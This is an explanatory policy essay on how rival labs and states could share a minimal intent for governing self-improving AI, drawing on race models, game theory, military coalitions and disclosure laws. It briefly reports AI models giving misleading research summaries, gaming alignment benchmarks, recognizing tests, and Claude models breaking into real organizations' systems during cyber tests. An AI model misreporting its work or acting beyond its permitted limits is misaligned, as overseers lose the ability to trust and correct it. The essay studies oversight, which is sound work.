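Suppose a lab wants to hand most of its AI research to AI systems. Agents would choose the experiments, run them, judge the results and change the code for the next model. The lab's staff would approve the largest training runs and read the agents' summaries.

Anthropic is already partway there. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) report that its models write more than 80 percent of the code it merges and lead 26 percent of its AI research and development. They count only development without human involvement as recursive self-improvement. The imagined lab wouldn't quite meet that definition, because people still approve some of the work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to separate self-improvement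 from routine AI development, and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. A percentage alone can't answer this, because a lab could keep people in charge of half the tasks but hand the most important ones to AI.

Under existential security, the answer depends on whether the plan raises or lowers total risk. The lab could argue that its agents would speed up safety research, and a critic could reply that they would speed up dangerous capabilities more. Neither could prove their case, so the lab would probably go ahead.

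The three harms raise more concerns. Misaligned agents could pass their flaws to their successors, a sudden lead could frighten a rival state, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might refuse an order or alert the public. These are reasons for caution but don't amount to a prohibition, and the lab could answer that letting a less careful rival get ahead would be worse on all three counts.

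Whether the plan preserves human control depends on what control requires. If it required only an off switch, the lab could proceed. If people must be able to tell when the work is going wrong, reading summaries won't be enough, as the models' misleading reports in Epoch AI's experiment showed. The lab could test its reviewers by planting errors in its agents' research and counting how many they catch. If they miss most, the plan violates the requirement of human control. If they catch nearly all and can stop the agents, the lab may hand over the work, but it would have to repeat the test as the agents improved.

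The superintelligence statement doesn't clearly cover the case. An automated researcher could be far from superintelligent, and the lab could deny that it was trying to build anything beyond that. The institute behind the statement has since made a separate demand. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), called for countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until the research to make it safe has been done. That demand would forbid the imagined plan, or at least delay it.

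Viatopia would rule out the handover if it were irreversible or left people unable to choose a different course. Otherwise, MacAskill's essay doesn't settle whether to allow it.

However the intent is worded, outsiders would need to know what the lab was doing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR on how much AI had sped up the company's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance explained 80 percent of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. A lab could redact the results of a planted-error test on the same grounds.

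### Wording that everyone accepts

The signatories of the Paris declaration want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Few people would object, but a lab can't tell from those words whether to release a useful model that has an unresolved safety concern.

Adding parties makes this problem worse. Suppose negotiators start with ten possible prohibitions, and each party has an 80 percent chance of accepting any one of them, independently of the others. Five parties would all accept about three of the ten on average. With 20 parties, the average falls to about 0.1, so most negotiations would end with no prohibitions. If the chance of acceptance were 99 percent, 20 parties would all accept about eight.

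Real parties don't decide independently, but the model suggests looking for prohibitions that almost nobody has a reason to oppose, instead of bargaining over contested ones until only vague wording is left. A prohibition on losing control of AI is a good candidate, because loss of control would hurt the party responsible as well as its rivals. A prohibition on concentrating power is harder to agree on, since somebody would gain from that power.

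A minimal intent that combined the more useful parts of the candidates might read:

> The purpose is to keep humanity's choices open while AI becomes more capable than people. In the end state, people can tell when any powerful AI system is going wrong, and can stop and correct it. Until then, nobody gives an AI system work or powers that people could not take back.

The purpose comes from viatopia, and the end state comes from human control. The last sentence is a constraint, included because the case for discretion is weakest where an error would be permanent. The imagined lab could automate its research under this wording only if its reviewers passed the planted-error test and could continue the work without the agents.

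Even this short text is not neutral. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both signed the Paris declaration, support publishing the weights of AI models, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the model. The draft would therefore count against publishing a model capable of causing serious harm by itself, and companies that depend on open models might refuse to sign. The wording also offers weak protection against concentrated power. A small group that used obedient AI to seize a country would violate the purpose, but its members could say that people were still in control.

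### Harms to avoid and a direction to take

MacAskill would probably find this draft too negative. He worries that without a positive vision, people will get whatever markets and competition between states produce, and he sees little reason to expect that to be close to the best available outcome. The captain at the river would also have lacked direction if given only constraints.

But the colonel's soldiers were at the river only because they had been ordered there. Labs and governments already have strong reasons to build AI, cure diseases with it and make money from it, so they don't need a common text to motivate them. A shared limit can guide their choices while they pursue their own aims. Stewart's evidence on commanders' statements also suggests that stating what to avoid is useful in itself.

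The objection is stronger for work that nobody would do in pursuit of their own aims. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an AI agreement between the United States and China. Such hardware may be essential for keeping control, but a lab earns little by developing it, and a rule against dangerous acts doesn't make anyone responsible for building it. The draft's end state helps a little because it describes an ability people must have, which someone has to build.

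### The values inside a positive aim

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) criticizes a goal many labs share. It cites disputes about intelligence and generality, the two ideas that make up the concept of AGI, and about the values behind claims that AGI is near or desirable. A field that adopts AGI as its common goal may therefore settle those disputes without discussing them.

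The same is true of "near-best", "humanity" and even "choices open". People who are certain they know the right way to live may see no value in preserving alternatives. Someone who values a simple life may not want material abundance. Rawls's method of looking for goods that everyone wants reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

A minimal intent must still contain some values, but it can contain few enough for people to see and argue about. The goal "people can stop it" reveals more about what its supporters value than "beneficial AI" does. Parties can also agree on that goal for different reasons. A religious leader might support it because humans should not surrender moral responsibility, a general because an uncontrollable weapon is useless, and a company because customers won't trust a product that nobody can correct.

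### Doing without a shared aim

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue instead for reforming institutions and building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. They agree that advanced AI is transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by the technology. AI might find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years, so someone should work on making trials faster and more efficient.

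They don't argue directly against a shared intent, but their programme mostly doesn't need one. A hospital can improve its trials and a bank can protect its computers whether or not OpenAI and the Chinese government agree about superintelligence. This approach also works when someone refuses to cooperate. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they do, an agreement among the leading labs would leave out many users.

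That is a good argument for starting on resilience now, which a minimal intent would not prevent. It is a less convincing argument for resilience as a substitute for shared intent. Resilience helps people recover from harm, so it is of limited use when the harm is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI's impacts. A warning is more useful if the labs have already agreed how to respond. Anthropic seems to want something like this. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that the company wants labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors.

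The disagreement depends largely on where the bottlenecks are. Hospitals, courts and regulators can slow the spread of AI through society, but a lab doesn't need their cooperation to use AI agents on its own research. The obstacle there is what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between agents' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended research. If the gap lasts, labs and governments will have years to strengthen institutions before they need a common rule about automated research. If it closes quickly, they could need the rule before those reforms are finished.

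## Whether rival labs and states meet the conditions for delegation by intent

A lab could sign a rule against giving AI systems "work or powers that people could not take back" and still be unable to follow it. The U.S. Army delegates by intent to people who are competent, share an understanding of the situation, trust one another and answer to a commander. Rival labs and governments would need some version of all four. Of the Army's other principles, the intent and the mission order don't yet exist for advanced AI, while the labs already have plenty of initiative. The Army's willingness to accept risk does not transfer well, because it assumes that most mistakes are recoverable.

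### Whether a lab can tell how it is doing

Anthropic has given outsiders an unusual amount to check. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

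METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

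Limited model capability is a poor basis for delegation because it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. A company that is safe only because its models can't do much harm needs a way to notice when they can. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Anthropic has also missed failures in its own records. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a batch that staff came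 across in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization. The batch contained a fourth break-in, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Other labs have done worse, or at least shown less. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophe and loss of control.

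The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the labs, so a different panel might have graded more generously. Companies that publish little also score badly, even if their private practices are good. But undisclosed good practices are of limited use for a shared intent, because rivals can't rely on them.

Governments aren't obviously better placed. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it had an incident of its own when Claude Mythos 5 acted against outside targets during a cyber test. In the United States, a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks and asked an official to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Until those reporting channels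 exist, the US government can't judge very well how its labs are doing.

Measurement is limited by a lack of methods as well as staff. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark. She worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' claims before the companies have made any that could be proven false.

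### One instruction on two timelines

Labs and governments also need a similar picture of what is happening. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, the group revised them sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

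The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model.

Outsiders may have revised their views too far in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted parts of the assessment, so outsiders are changing their plans based on evidence they can't inspect.

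Others expect a much longer wait. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His estimates have moved closer too. In April 2025 he had told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. Some of the gap between Erdil and the AI Futures Project exists because they use different milestones. AI could replace a lab's researchers years before it replaced electricians.

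Suppose both sides accept the same instruction not to hand AI research to AI until human reviewers can reliably catch errors planted in its work. Suppose also that developing a trustworthy test of the reviewers takes two years, until the end of 2028. A lab that believes Lifland and colleagues expects to have the superhuman researcher at least a year before it has the test, so it would have to slow down or stop in 2027 to obey. If a lab instead plans around Erdil's median date, it expects to have the test more than a decade before full automation and can obey while deploying more AI agents every month.

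A rival watching those two labs would see one halt and the other expand, and could easily conclude that the second had broken the agreement. Yet even on Erdil's numbers, there is about a one-in-five chance that the test would arrive too late, which is reason enough to start developing it now. The choice of timeline matters much more for whether to pause, since a one-year pause sacrifices far less than one that might last until 2040. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

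Tying the instruction to an event raises the same problem as tying an alignment deadline to one, because the labs would have to agree that the event had happened. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, which it revised in its August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If one company and a reviewer with access to its private data can't settle whether a threshold has been crossed, rivals without that access will find it harder.

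Governments can also mean different things by the same word. "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump published in September 2026, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A government that signed a rule about superintelligence could therefore mean a chatbot or a system that outperforms everyone alive. Shattuck's officers disagreed in the same way about "delay", even though they had served in the same army.

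### A race in which everyone fears disaster

Trust matters because a careful lab can lose to a careless one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each lab has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest skill minus precaution builds advanced AI first, then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

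Every lab values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the lab doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a careful rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs know that their skills are 1.4 and 1.1, and that e is 1. The leader can set its precaution level no higher than 0.3, the size of its lead. If it went higher, the other lab could cut its own precautions and win, and it would rather risk disaster than lose. The chance of disaster is therefore 70 percent. If e were 0.5, the other lab would be less willing to take that risk, so the leader could raise its precautions to 0.6 and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

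In general, the winner's level of precaution depends on what the n labs know:

- If nobody knows any lab's skill, including their own, it is μ/(ne).
- If each lab knows only its own skill, c, it is c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If everyone knows every lab's skill, it is Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's advantage over the runner-up.

None of these can exceed 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, averaging over all possible skill levels gives the following chances of disaster:

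| What the labs know | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous here when labs know more about progress. A lab that learns it is weak can win only by skimping on safety, so a stronger lab has to skimp too. When everyone can see that the race is close, both leader and follower risk losing if they are very cautious. In the five-lab case, competition has already removed most of the precautions, so information makes less difference. Reducing enmity helps more. If enmity (e) fell to 0.5, the chance of disaster among five fully informed labs would drop from 67 to 45 percent.

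The labs in the model learn about one another's skill but never about one another's precautions, and they can't make binding promises, so the result isn't a general argument for secrecy. Sharing a safety technique would make precautions easier to take, and proof that a rival was being careful could remove a reason to skip them. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is closer to the risky kind of information, because a rival can learn from it how fast it has to move but not how careful Anthropic is being.

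The real race also lasts for years, it may not have a single winner, and governments can intervene in it. Those differences could make it safer, but it probably has closer to five serious competitors than two.

### What rivals have done so far

The labs have cooperated on safety when they had to give up little. In March 2025, leading American labs agreed through their industry body to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models in a dispute over commercial use, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working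 inside the companies could go rogue, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Some cooperation has required larger sacrifices. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026. Anthropic has also given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. However, Abdullahi (2026) reports questions about whether a reviewer that close to a company can stay independent, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

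The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their remaining promises depend on what competitors do. Conditional promises can support cooperation, as long as each lab can see whether the others have met the condition. If none can, every lab may keep going while it waits for proof that the others have stopped.

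Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company at the frontier starts a "race to the top" that raises standards for everyone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's list of sacrifices the company made for safety, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's disclosure law. Such sacrifices are better evidence of a company's aims than its mission statement. But critics point to the company's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". A lab that believes this will treat any rival's lead as a danger, which means a high e in the race model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the comment better.

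Trust between American and Chinese labs is lower. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such copying also undermines a pause, since a lab that stops can't be sure its lead will last. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher if an American lab developed one soon.

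The two governments have cooperated on one narrow point. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a small example of minimal intent because it identifies an outcome both sides want to avoid and lets each arrange its own command system, but it has no means of verification. The two governments have since diverged on wider questions. China proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025, and two months later an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

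Each government also restricts the other's access to AI technology. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers running a restricted model on computers overseas but not using it through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

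China's commerce ministry said one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse, which Washington also wants. Export controls can also give a government the legal means to enforce an agreement later. But for now they make it harder for researchers on either side to examine the other's best systems, and neither government has offered the other a way to check what its labs are doing.

### Disclosure laws as a back-brief

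Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that voluntary promises were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Disclosure laws are the main candidate to replace them, but they work as a back-brief only to the extent that a regulator can send back a weak plan.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and explain material changes to the framework. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties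 of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee large developers. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate those models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained power to enforce them a year later. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the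 chapter on safety and security, but the act's duties still apply to both.

The European arrangement comes closest to a back-brief, because the Commission can demand more information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. California can punish a company for breaking its own plan but can't send back a weak one, so companies have a reason to promise less in documents with legal force. According to Mowshowitz, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

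None of these laws gives companies a shared purpose to brief back. Sherman's reply to Grant was informative because Grant had told him what the campaign was for. A developer's framework explains how the company will manage its own risks by its own standard, so two companies can comply fully while following conflicting plans. Publishing the frameworks does at least let each company see the other's plan, which Moltke's army commanders could not do in 1914.

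The White House accord adds commitments but no legal duty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which also reports that the government is considering giving the terms legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

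Rival governments such as the United States and China don't have to tell each other what their military or intelligence agencies are building, and a law that binds a company can't make that company's government disclose anything to a rival state.

### The optimistic reading

Rival labs and states have better grounds for cooperation than their public quarrels suggest. All of them would suffer in a global catastrophe. Researchers at rival labs have often worked together before, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write a paper urging developers to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring. Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements on AI safety. Some of the industry's leaders have begun to call for slower development. In the July index, the reviewer David Krueger welcomed those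 calls but criticized the labs' lack of progress on safety.

Shared staff and research make it more likely that labs mean the same thing by a failed safety test, but they do less to align the executives and officials who make the final decisions. The common interest in survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the race model already includes it. Every lab in the model gives a disaster the lowest possible value, yet two fully informed rivals still run a 42 percent risk of one because they have no way to be careful without losing.

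The following judgements are about labs and governments as groups:

| Condition | Labs | States | What would improve it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Partly met by the leaders, absent at several others | Partly met in a few countries | Tests of whether people catch planted failures |
| Shared understanding | Partly met | Mostly absent | Agreed signs that AI research has become dangerous to automate |
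| Trust and aligned aims | Partly met on safety research, absent on pausing | Absent between the US and China, apart from nuclear command | Proof of a rival's precautions that doesn't reveal its methods |
| Accountability | Partly met | Absent | A regulator that can send back a weak plan |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come closest to meeting the conditions, and the three could probably agree on a joint test sooner than a larger group. But if only those three paused, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs, which all scored lower on safety, could take the lead.

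## How a shared intent could be issued without a commander

Nobody can order Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs to pause alongside the three leaders. In an army, a commander chooses the intent, assigns resources, settles disputes about what the intent means, and removes officers who ignore it. A shared intent for AI would require another way to do each of these jobs. The closest military comparison is a coalition, whose members formally follow a common commander but keep command of their own troops.

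### NATO's caveats in Afghanistan

In the spring of 2006, a Norwegian unit came under attack during a riot in Meymana, in northwestern Afghanistan. The Norwegians were outgunned and asked nearby NATO forces for help. *NATO at War* (2014) recounts that the coalition's headquarters could not send any, mainly because Germany had forbidden its troops to leave their own area. The British eventually sent a relief force, but a senior American general called the episode "a near thing".

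NATO calls such restrictions caveats. Some contingents could fight only in self-defence, and others could not operate at night or in snow. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) reports between 50 and 80 known caveats in Afghanistan. Each contingent also had an officer with a "red card" who could refuse the coalition's orders. A refusal can be wise. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO's supreme commander, Wesley Clark, wanted British troops to block an airport's runways to stop Russia from reinforcing its soldiers there. The British general Mike Jackson refused, telling him, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you."

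The common intent did sustain a long mission with many contributors. The Belfer Center notes that NATO took over the force in Afghanistan in 2003 and stayed for most of the next two decades. By the end of 2009, 16 countries had at least 500 soldiers there. *NATO at War* argues that the opt-outs made this possible, because governments would have voted against most missions if a yes vote had obliged them to take part in everything.

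But the intent did not determine who would fight, or where. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers from a contingent of about 2,800, and Germany 29 from about 4,200. NATO as a whole did only the first of a commander's four jobs, choosing the intent. Each government decided which troops to contribute and what the mission required of them, and only that government could remove its officers.

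Auerswald and Saideman (2014), in *NATO in Afghanistan*, trace the differences to domestic politics, using more than 250 interviews. Parties in a coalition government had to bargain over any deployment, and the reluctant ones asked for restrictions. Of the eight larger contributors that had coalition governments for at least part of the war, only Denmark had loose caveats. Elsewhere, a lot depended on individuals. Canadian officers had to phone Ottawa before risky operations and sometimes waited a day or more for an answer. After General Rick Hillier became head of Canada's armed forces in 2005, they could usually act first and explain later. Public support explains less, since Poland had loose caveats even though only about a fifth of Poles supported the mission.

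The evidence has limits because governments classify many of their rules, and because more than 30 of the roughly 85 people interviewed for *Comparing Caveats* were Canadians, who had reason to resent less flexible allies. Still, two of its findings are useful for a group without a commander. First, officers could plan around caveats they knew about, whereas several senior commanders called unstated ones "insidious". Second, countries that did what the coalition asked gained influence, which gave members a reason to cooperate even though nobody could punish them. Canada, for example, seems to have had more say than Germany despite sending fewer troops.

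### Focal points

A group can sometimes settle on one option without anyone choosing it for them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. People choose it because each expects the other to expect it, even if another place would be better for meeting.

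Schelling thought that simple lines made better focal points than matters of degree. Two enemies can both recognize "no gas", but a rule allowing some gas leaves open how much, where and against whom. For the same reason, "only humans decide to use nuclear weapons" is a better focal point for AI than "keep risks acceptable". A summit host can therefore be useful without any authority over its guests. It can put one such sentence in front of them while everybody is watching, so that each knows the others have seen it.

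A focal point is enough when the parties mainly want to match, but rival labs may each want to get ahead as well.

### How much confidence each side needs

The assurance game describes parties who would like to cooperate but are afraid of doing so alone. Suppose two labs have agreed on an intent, and each must decide whether to hold to it or depart from it. These are the payoffs to one lab:

| | Rival holds | Rival departs |
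|---|---|---|
| Lab holds | 4 | 0 |
| Lab departs | 3 | 3 |

If the lab thinks its rival will hold with probability p, holding is worth 4p on average and departing is worth 3. The lab should hold only if p is above 0.75. Both labs do best if both hold, yet two labs that are each 70 percent confident that the other will hold will both depart.

The more labs there are, the more confident each must be in every other lab. If there are five labs and a single departure spoils the result, each lab has to be 75 percent sure that none of the other four will depart. If the four decide independently, each lab needs about 93 percent confidence in each of the others. With 20 labs, it needs about 98.5 percent.

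A declaration can help here even without penalties. A lab that intends to depart gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by pretending it will hold. A lab's promise to hold is therefore some evidence that it plans to.

Now suppose that departing alone is worth 5, because the lab that departs wins the race. Holding is still worth 4p, but departing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, which is more for every possible p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better communication alone won't solve it. Even a lab that is certain its rival will hold will depart, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 4. Promises also stop being credible, because a lab that plans to depart now wants its rival to hold and has a reason to lie.

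A penalty can make holding worthwhile. Suppose a lab loses 4 if its departure is detected, and the chance of detection is one half. The expected penalty is then 2, which is enough for any lab that is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold. Repeated rounds can also make holding worthwhile, even without an enforcer. If each lab can see a departure and responds by never holding again, a lab that departs gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Holding is then worthwhile as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But if the winner of one round could gain a permanent lead, there may be no later round in which to retaliate, so reciprocity is least reliable where AI would give its first developer the most power.

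It is hard to tell which game the labs are in. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That reasoning fits both games, because in either one a lab should depart if its rivals do. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure its rivals would hold. Anthropic has promised to do more in that case, which suggests it believes it is in an assurance game, but nobody has been able to test the promise.

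### Orchestration

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use the term "orchestration" for governing through intermediaries when an organization has little power over the people it wants to influence. The organization finds intermediaries who already share its goal and supports them with money, information, publicity or official recognition. For example, the UN Environment Programme helped establish the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many companies use to report their effects on the environment.

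AI safety frameworks developed in much this way. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company to try it published a policy that September. The British and South Korean governments then persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks of their own. Outside groups now track and grade the frameworks, as in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Orchestration can partly replace a commander's power to assign resources, because a government can pay for tests that no lab would fund for its rivals' benefit. It is weaker at correcting anyone, because the orchestrator cannot command its intermediaries, who in turn cannot command the labs. The intermediaries also rely on the labs for access, which a lab can withdraw from a reviewer it dislikes.

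### Experimentalist governance

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed the idea of experimentalist governance from their work on the European Union. It has four steps. Central and local bodies agree on a broad, provisional goal and on ways to measure progress. Local bodies then have wide discretion over how to pursue the goal. In return, they report their results and explain them to peers who have tried other methods. Finally, the group uses what it learned to revise its measures, its procedures and, if necessary, the goal.

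In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Sabel and David Victor apply this to climate change, with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as their model. In 1987 governments agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main ones, CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. Committees of specialists, many from the industries that used the chemicals, examined possible substitutes and reported which uses could end. In 1990 governments moved to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a reason to take part. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, reviews have exposed weak pledges but have not led governments to replace them.

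For AI, the provisional part could be the test of whether people can tell when a system is going wrong. Each lab would design its own exercise with planted errors and report how many its reviewers caught. Every few months, the labs' specialists would compare methods, drop tests that had become too easy and raise the required score. These comparisons could also settle disputes over what the common purpose means, because peers would have to say whether a lab's method serves it and why.

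The parties being constrained would also be revising the constraint, so labs that all found a test inconvenient could agree that it was out of date. The group could guard against this by letting specialists change the tests but requiring governments to approve any change to the purpose. Trial and error is also a poor method for steps that might be irreversible, such as handing control to AI.

### Six attempts

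Governments, companies and campaigners have made several attempts to state something in common about AI.

| Attempt | Issued by | What it fixed | What it left open | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A shared view that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm | What anyone had to do about it | More summits and an international scientific report |
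| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The UK and South Korea, with 16 companies and later four more | A public framework with risk thresholds, and no development or deployment if a company can't keep risks below them | Where each company sets its thresholds | Public updates from each company |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | The UN General Assembly | A scientific panel and regular meetings of governments | Any common aim or limit, and all military AI | Yearly reports from the panel |
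| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Campaigners, with more than 300 prominent signatories | A request that governments agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | Which limits | None |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Governments at a UN arms conference | Two years for experts to draft rules | Whether the rules will be binding | None yet, apart from the drafting deadline |
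| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | The British government, as a proposal to the G20 | Human control as the core principle, with four guardrails | Who will sign, the exact standards and the consequences of a breach | None announced |

None of them gives anybody the job of deciding whether a party has broken its word.

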